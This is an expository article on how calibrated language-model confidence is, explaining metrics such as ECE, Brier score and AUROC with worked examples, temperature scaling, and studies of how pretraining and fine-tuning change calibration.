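# Calibration of Language Model Probabilities and the Constraint Losses Used to Improve It in Fine-Tuning

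## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. A language model also assigns probabilities to the text it produces, so it can be tested the same way. If it is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be correct.

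People often cannot check a model's answer, so they have to rely mostly on the confidence that comes with it. Of two models that are each right 90% of the time, one that gives low confidence to its mistakes is more useful than one that does not. Yet developers seldom publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them.

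After pretraining, language models are often close to calibrated on some tasks. The later stages of training, which turn them into assistants, tend to raise their confidence above their accuracy. Some methods try to correct this by adding a calibration term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Whether such a term works depends a good deal on how one defines the model's confidence and which metric one uses for calibration error.

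### From logits to token probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text, the last layer of the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

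$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contained only A, B, C and D, with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so the probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

To generate text, the software draws a token from this distribution (or simply takes the most probable one), appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

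$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training changes the network's weights, and with them the logits, usually in stages. Pretraining fits the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, producing a pretrained model, or base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on prompts paired with the desired answers. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. It can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model trained on the judgements scores new answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model on the pairs themselves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems whose final answers a program can check, and reinforces the attempts that pass. The standard RLVR reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so,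 as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out, a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

### Calibrated about what?

The usual definition fits on one line:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied this definition of calibration to image and document classifiers, and work on language models adopted it. Calibration describes a model's answers to a set of questions, not any single answer. A model can be calibrated on trivia but not on law. It can also be calibrated on a mixture of the two but on neither alone. For example, if it gives equal numbers of answers at 0.8 in each subject, and these are right 95% of the time in one and 65% in the other, they are right 80% of the time overall.

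The line also leaves two blanks, "correct" and "confidence", and researchers fill them in quite different ways.

In the narrowest sense, calibration concerns the next token. A model is calibrated if, over all the places in a body of text where it gives some token a probability of 0.3, that token comes next 30% of the time. A prediction counts as correct if the text continues that way, whether or not the resulting statement is true. For example, *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Such a model may be well calibrated on text and still be badly wrong about what bananas usually look like.

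In a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, so the model's next-token probabilities can be read as its confidence in each option. The model also gives some probability to tokens that are not among the options, so the usual procedure is to divide the probability of each letter from A to D by the sum of all four. If the raw values are 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, they sum to 0.75, and the confidence in A is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6.

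Calibration is harder to measure for free-form answers because the probability of the right answer is spread over many strings. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Long strings also get low probabilities because many token probabilities are multiplied together. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. This score is between 0 and 1, but there is no general reason for it to equal the probability that the answer is right.

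Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, move from strings to meanings. They take a function $B$ that assigns every possible output $z$ to a class of outputs with the same meaning, and add up the probabilities within each class $k$:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

Researchers can't sum over all strings, so they sample several answers to the same question, use another language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, and count how often each form appears. If seven of ten samples reduce to "Paris", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. The model is calibrated over meanings if, among questions where the most common meaning makes up 70% of the samples, that meaning is right 70% of the time.

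A model can also write out its confidence, as in "Paris, 80%". This is called veralised confidence, and it is the only one of these numbers that ordinary users see. The model generates it as text rather than calculating it from the probability of the tokens in "Paris". The two also seem to be separate inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the models' internal activations that carries information about whether an answer is accurate, and another that controls the confidence they write down. These directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). If that holds generally, we should not expect training that fixes one kind of confidence to fix the other automatically.

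Finally, some tasks require the outputs themselves to occur with particular frequencies. A model asked to toss a fair coin should produce heads in half of its runs, though neither answer is right in any single run. This is a separate goal with its own training methods. It is easy to confuse with the sampling method above, which uses output frequencies to estimate confidence in a factual answer.

Even for one kind of confidence, the measured value can depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open chat models on four question-answering datasets. They fixed each model's answers and changed only the text placed before an answer when they computed its token probability. The average length-corrected score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and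 a probability. On the same answers, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. A published calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence the researchers measured and what text preceded the answer.

### The metrics, on one example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The model is overconfident at 0.9 and exactly calibrated at 0.6. Its overall accuracy is 69%.

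Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Real confidences take many values, so one first sorts the answers into $M$ bins, commonly ten or fifteen of equal width, and compares the averages in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. In the example this is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.09. A reliability diagram draws the same comparison, with accuracy plotted against confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it.

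ECE uses only the probability of the answer the model chose. When there are fixed options, one can ask for more, namely that every option's probability be accurate. Class-wise ECE does the binning separately for each of the $K$ options and averages:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_{bk}}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of questions on which option $k$ received a probability in bin $b$, $\text{conf}(b,k)$ is the average of those probabilities, and $\text{acc}(b,k)$ is the share of those questions on which $k$ was the right answer. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.3 whenever B is its second choice, but B is right in only a tenth of those cases, this error raises class-wise ECE but not ECE. An even stricter definition requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. *Classifier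 Calibration* (2021) notes that checking this may need so many bins that most stay empty.

The Brier score drops the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 22.2. Dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222, and lower scores are better.

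Log loss charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

The log loss for the example is 0.662. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Pretraining minimises log loss summed over tokens, with the actual next token as the outcome.

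Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, meaning that the best expected score goes to whoever states the true probability. For the Brier score the check is short. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the stated confidence is $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. Some natural-looking penalties lack this property. With the absolute difference $|p - y|$, for example, someone who is 70% sure gets the lowest expected penalty by stating 100%, so using it as a training target would reward overconfidence.

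AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and 1,059 pairs are ties, so AUROC is (720 + 529.5)/2,139 = 0.584. Random confidences would score 0.5 on average. Halving every confidence would keep the order the same, so it would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin calibration.

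### Splitting the Brier score

ECE and AUROC pick up different virtues, and the Brier score contains a version of each. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts in 1973. In the notation of Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, with $F$ for the stated probability and $Y$ for the outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\bigl[(F - E[Y \mid F])^2\bigr]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}\bigl(E[Y \mid F]\bigr)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

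Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name, lower is better. It measures much the same thing as ECE, and in the example it equals 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Here it equals 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.69)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.69)² = 0.0054. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers and equals 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the expected total, 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222.

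If the model instead assigned a confidence of 0.69 to every answer, ECE would be zero, because confidence would equal accuracy in the only occupied bin. But identical confidences would not help a user decide which answers to trust. It would be better to lower 0.9 to 0.75 and leave 0.6 unchanged. ECE would still be zero, and the user could tell which group of answers is more accurate.

| Confidences given to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
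|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.662 | 0.584 |
| 0.69 every time | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.619 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.607 | 0.584 |

ECE cannot separate the last two rows, but the Brier score and log loss both rank the informative repair first. They also rank the constant ahead of the original, even though the original at least separates the groups. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the rule of thumb that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. The original fails this test, with a resolution of 0.0054 and a reliability error of 0.0135, so its overconfidence worsens its Brier score more than its ability to discriminate improves it.

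*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves a corresponding split for every strictly proper score, not only squared error. For the log loss in the example, the three parts are 0.055, 0.012 and 0.619. When an extra training term lowers a Brier score or a log loss, it is worth checking which part changed, because the score also falls if the model merely answers more questions correctly.

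### What ECE leaves out

The constant 0.69 is the most obvious problem with ECE, and the others come from the bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions sorted into five bins. Sorting the same predictions into ten bins gives 0.176. One of the confidences is exactly 0.7, on the edge between two bins, and moving it from the lower bin to the upper raises the ECE to 0.236. ECE is much more stable with thousands of predictions, but models tend to give confidences near the top of the range, so one or two bins can carry nearly all the weight even in a large test. Some researchers instead use bins that hold equal numbers of answers, and others use smoothed estimates that need no bins.

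Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.81, of which 45 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.89, of which 40 are right. It is underconfident by 0.09 on the first group and overconfident by 0.09 on the second, and its less confident answers are more accurate. But in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

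Measuring only the top answer can also make a method look better calibrated than it is. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, on the ImageNet image collection. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a class-conditional version of the error, computed on the same predictions, fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. More generally, they found that a method fitted to one calibration measure scores best on measures built the same way, which is a reason to be suspicious of a low ECE from a model trained to lower ECE.

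When Kim and Kang compared the ECE of verbalised confidence with that of token probability, the choice of calibration-error estimator mattered less than the text before the answer. Switching among four estimators changed the difference between the two ECEs by 0.005 to 0.027. Changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287 on average, about as much as the difference itself (0.304), and in 8 of the 20 combinations this reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE. The AUROC of the token probabilities also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt had changed how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the level of the scores.

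### Temperature scaling

The cheapest repair for overconfidence leaves the trained network untouched. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the probabilities of the four letters from earlier change from 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 to 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16. Their order never changes, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same.

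To choose $T$, one minimises log loss on labelled questions that the model has not trained on. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0 and the model approaches total confidence, which is a risk with a small set of questions.

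Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly hard to beat. On one 110-layer image classifier trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with a parameter for every pair of classes, overfitted the small labelled set and raised ECE to 25.5%.

Temperature scaling is limited because it adjusts every confidence with the same number. Suppose the 100 questions of the running example each had two options. The best-fitting temperature is then about 1.94. It lowers 0.9 to 0.756, which is almost perfectly calibrated, but it also lowers 0.6, which needed no correction, to 0.552. ECE drops from 0.09 to about 0.02. AUROC remains 0.584, because with two options a change of temperature cannot reorder the answers, though with three or more it can slightly. Temperature scaling therefore corrects the overall level of confidence but barely helps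 separate right answers from wrong ones. A training method that takes far more compute ought to beat this baseline, and ideally it should raise AUROC as well.

Chatbot users may know temperature as a setting that makes text more or less varied. That setting uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but someone chooses its value by taste instead of fitting it to labelled answers.

### Should generation probabilities match confidence at all?

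Wagner and Abend think that much of this measurement rests on a mistake when researchers apply it to the token probabilities of chat models. They distinguish distribution estimation, which means reproducing the probabilities with which things occur, from response prediction, which means returning one output that is right or wrong.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a good estimate of its distribution gives heads a probability of 0.7. But someone who wants to guess as many tosses correctly as possible should say heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing heads at random on 70% of tosses is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The most accurate guesser therefore says heads with probability 1, which is overconfident by 0.3 if read as confidence. Similarly, if a language model's best answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right, the model is most accurate when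 it always generates that answer.

Wagner and Abend argue that fine-tuning pushes models towards this second task. The example answers in SFT are somebody's best responses. Reinforcement learning rewards single outputs, so a model earns the highest average reward by putting all its probability on the best one, though in practice developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Many studies have found that the token probabilities of tuned models are higher than their accuracy. Wagner and Abend take this as support for their view, and say that the usual diagnosis of a calibration failure is a "category error".

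The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that answers are drawn at random. If the software always takes the most probable answer, a model with 0.7 on heads and a model with 1.0 on heads produce identical output and have identical accuracy. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer either model, and the one with 0.7 also provides a usable confidence. Wagner and Abend's own definitions allow for this, since they describe a predictor as a decision rule on top of a learned distribution. Reinforcement learning does draw answers at random during training, so it does push the probability towards 1. The objection therefore shows that training for accuracy does nothing to keep generation probabilities equal to the chance of being right, and may well make them less equal. A developer who wants them equal is not necessarily confused, but has to train for that separately, as a calibration term in the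 loss does.

The objection applies to every confidence computed from how likely a tuned model is to generate an answer to a question. These confidences include the normalised probabilities of options A to D, the probability of a whole answer string, and the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, which is also a measure of how often the model generates an answer. The objection does not apply to the next-token calibration of a pretrained model, whose task is to estimate a distribution, although that distribution is over texts and may not match the facts they describe. It also does not apply to requests for a random draw, which have no single correct output.

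The argument favours verbalised confidence. If a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, "70%" is the accurate answer to how likely heads is, so training a model for accuracy encourages that answer. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction and recommend it as the sound way to get probabilities from a language model. They concede that the percentages current models state are often poorly calibrated, but argue that better training can fix this without conflicting with the goal of answering well.

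They also make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator, and a fitted temperature is arguably a very small one. The reason to treat its output as a measure of confidence is that it was fitted to labelled answers. A developer can still generate text from the original logits and use the rescaled ones only to report the model's confidence.

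## Are pretrained models calibrated, and how much does fine-tuning change that?

Pretrained models are often well calibrated when they answer a question directly and the prompt makes the expected format clear. Fine-tuning usually makes their token probabilities a worse guide to whether an answer is right, but the size of the effect varies. In nine matched comparisons published in 2026, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.5 to 21 percentage points. However, fine-tuning often improves the calibration of the confidence that models state in words.

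### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Pretraining minimizes log loss (usually called cross-entropy) on the next token, with no separate target for calibration. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so an ideal model would be calibrated. But that can't explain why real models, which are imperfect, are calibrated.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration. Suppose we replace each of a trained model's confidences $v$ with $\kappa(v)$, using the same rule $\kappa$ for every question. The model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule lowers its expected loss.

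If answers given at 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, changing 0.9 to 0.75 must lower the loss, because the true frequency always gives the lowest loss. If they are right 90% of the time, no other value can lower it. This argument assumes only that relabelling the model's confidences would not lower the loss, so it applies even if the model is inaccurate.

A neural network can't represent every conceivable rule, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth ones, in which the correction $\kappa(v) - v$ changes no faster than $v$ itself. The post-processing gap (pGap) is the most that such a rule can take off the expected squared error. The smooth calibration error (smCE) is a relative of ECE that needs no bins. It is the largest average of $(y - v)\,\eta(v)$ over all functions $\eta$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than $v$. For any model,

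$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{pGap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

In the running example, smCE is 0.09 and the gap is 0.0135, so the inequality becomes 0.0081 ≤ 0.0135 ≤ 0.18. A similar result holds for log loss, with the corrections applied to logits. A model with no easy improvements left must therefore be close to calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues think it is plausible that large trained networks have no easy improvements left, though the theorem doesn't prove it. A smooth correction needs only a few extra layers, so training should already have found it. Two known failures fit this explanation. Logistic regression minimises log loss but can still be badly calibrated, because it passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve whose shape it can't change. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were flexible enough, but they had been trained to fit small datasets almost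 perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to what would lower the loss on new images. Language models are pretrained on so much text, much of it used only once, that their losses on training text and new text stay close together.

### From tokens to meanings

So far, the argument only explains why a single prediction, such as the next token, might be calibrated. Users care whether the answer "Paris" is right, however the sentence is worded, so Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to the meanings of answers.

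Take all the questions on which the model's most common meaning has confidence $c$. Multiply the probability of every string with that meaning by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that all the probabilities again sum to 1. The confidence becomes

$$c' = \frac{c\,e^{\tau}}{c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c}$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $e^{\tau} = 0.643$, for example, the new confidence is 0.6. On a single question, the adjustment changes the log loss by

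$$\ln\bigl(c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c\bigr) - \tau y$$

where $y$ is 1 if the correct answer has that meaning and 0 if not. At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - y$, and its average over the questions is confidence minus accuracy. If the model is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the slope is 0.1, so making all the "Paris" strings a little less likely would reduce the loss. The slope is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general equivalence: for any way of grouping strings, a model is calibrated over the groups exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

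However, the model generates text one token at a time, so to produce fewer "Paris" answers it has to change its probabilities from the first token, which may be "It's" or "The". Its internal state must therefore already contain a good estimate of how likely it is to answer "Paris", whether or not that answer is correct. This is plausible for a trivia question, but much less so when the model solves a maths problem by chain of thought, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

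The equivalence has a full proof, but the claim that pretraining finds these adjustments whenever they are easy to learn rests on weaker theorems and on experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They put five examples in each prompt and sampled 50 answers per question. Nearly all the pretrained models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest.

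With chain of thought, the pretrained models became underconfident on the maths problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the 50 samples gave it. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated, as the theory implies.

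### The format matters for pretrained models

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), which tested pretrained models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model only had to answer with a letter, the largest models were well calibrated, even on questions based on popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

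Small changes to the task made calibration worse. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Asking the model whether one of its own answers was true also worked poorly when the prompt contained no examples, and the probabilities bunched around 50%. It worked reasonably well with 20 examples.

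They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether their answer would be right. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model had a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions but 0.431 on a story-completion task, where it predicted it would fail on almost every passage. Adding that task and two others to the training lowered the story-completion score to 0.108. So good calibration on one kind of question did not carry over to another without training on it.

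### Before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI published the most cited comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, ECE was about ten times higher, at 0.074, though that is still an average gap of only about seven percentage points. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so the loss of calibration didn't come with an overall change in knowledge. The report's calibration plots include the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. If the ECE figures do too, they are not comparable with the ECE of the top answer alone, because they are lowered by the many options that the model rightly gave almost no probability.

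Kadavath and colleagues had already seen something similar in a brief test of an RLHF model. It looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The same temperature worked on all three, so RLHF had mainly raised this model's overall confidence while preserving the information about which answers were likely to be right.

In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the chat models built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. Averaged over the tasks, every chat model had a higher ECE than its pretrained counterpart.

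Without examples in the prompt, the pretrained models were underconfident because they assigned much of their probability to tokens other than the option letters, and He et al. used the letters' raw probabilities without dividing by their sum. Adding five examples to the prompt removed most of this calibration error. The same examples hardly changed the calibration of the chat models, which were overconfident with or without them.

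He and colleagues then followed two models through the stages of training. In the Llama-based model, confidence rose during SFT and again during reinforcement learning. In Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B, confidence stayed level during SFT and jumped during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only fine-tuned model that kept the calibration of its pretrained base model. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, but they also used Zephyr. The two results therefore confirm the measurement on one model family, but are weaker evidence on whether SFT is generally harmless.

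In more recent models, fine-tuning changes calibration unevenly. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. For each model, they measured the calibration of both the option probabilities and the percentage the model stated when asked how likely its answer was to be right.

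| Model and test | ECE of option probabilities, before → after (%) | ECE of stated confidence, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
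| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

The option probabilities became less calibrated in all nine comparisons. Mistral's ECE on MMLU rose from 1.2% to 22.3% while its accuracy only went from 59.6% to 59.7%, so here too the model became more confident without becoming more accurate. But Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose by only 0.5 to 5.4 points, and the model was still decently calibrated after Meta's post-training, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't have to cause severe miscalibration. We can't tell from these comparisons which part of each developer's post-training made the difference, because they only cover the models before and after it.

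Results vary even more for models that take images as well as text. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared several of them before and after fine-tuning on nine datasets and found no consistent change in calibration.

Commercial models can be extremely overconfident at the top of the confidence scale. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o's was on 22.7%. A correction based only on raw confidence must assign the same corrected confidence to all of a model's answers at 1.0, whether they are right or wrong. Even so, after a correction fitted to labelled answers, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark in that study.

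### Stated confidence can improve

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked whether chat models could simply say how confident they were. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama-2-70B-chat on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When a model gave one answer and a probability together, the stated probability had a lower ECE than the model's own answer distribution in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4 on trivia, ECE was 0.024 instead of 0.078. (Tian and colleagues describe the gaps in their ECE as squared, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

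Tian and colleagues showed that a model's stated confidence is often better calibrated than the agreement among its sampled answers. Other researchers often cite this as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability, but the companies didn't offer token probabilities for most of the models tested, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed. For the Claude models, they also kept a default setting that discards the less likely tokens, which makes samples agree more often and so raises the measured confidence.

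Calibration depended heavily on the prompt. On the science questions, asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, cut its ECE from 0.201 to 0.056. On the same questions, asking ChatGPT for its answer first and the probability in a second message raised its ECE from 0.234 to 0.340, worse than the 0.256 from sampling.

A lower ECE didn't always mean more useful confidences. On trivia questions, Llama-2-70B-chat's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.071, compared with 0.151 for confidence estimated by sampling. But after temperature scaling corrected the overall level of both, stated confidence had the worse Brier score (0.186, compared with 0.156 for sampling) because it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

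The results of the 2026 comparison were less favourable. Fine-tuning lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six of the nine cases, but never below that of the option probabilities. The two studies differ in model size, question type and the measure that stated confidence was compared with, any of which might explain the disagreement. Stated confidence from a small open model is probably not a safe replacement for its token probabilities.

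### Overconfidence looks worse on hard questions

Fine-tuning improved stated confidence less than some of the results suggest. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on all three tests was just under 50% before fine-tuning and about 91% afterwards. Its accuracy after fine-tuning was 82% on ARC-Easy, 76% on CommonsenseQA and 68% on MMLU. The ECEs of 8.5%, 15.9% and 23.7% are almost exactly the differences between a fixed 91% and these accuracies. The model went from underconfident to overconfident, so whether its calibration improved depends on how hard the questions are.

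The same holds for any kind of confidence. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE is 0.1 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.5 on one where it gets 50% right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a range of models on problems from two years of the American Mathematics Competitions, and all had an ECE above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. These ECEs are far higher than any in the table for option probabilities, but the problems are also harder and require long solutions.

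Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which had already been fine-tuned, before and after RLVR on a harder competition, AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. So RLVR made the overconfidence worse, but most of it was there before this training began.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of stated confidence in stronger commercial models. It tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions written for the benchmark. The questions were of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and a probability. Someone who guesses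 at random and always says 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. Newer models were not reliably better, but each company's larger models beat its smaller ones from the same generation. The best models were not consistently overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

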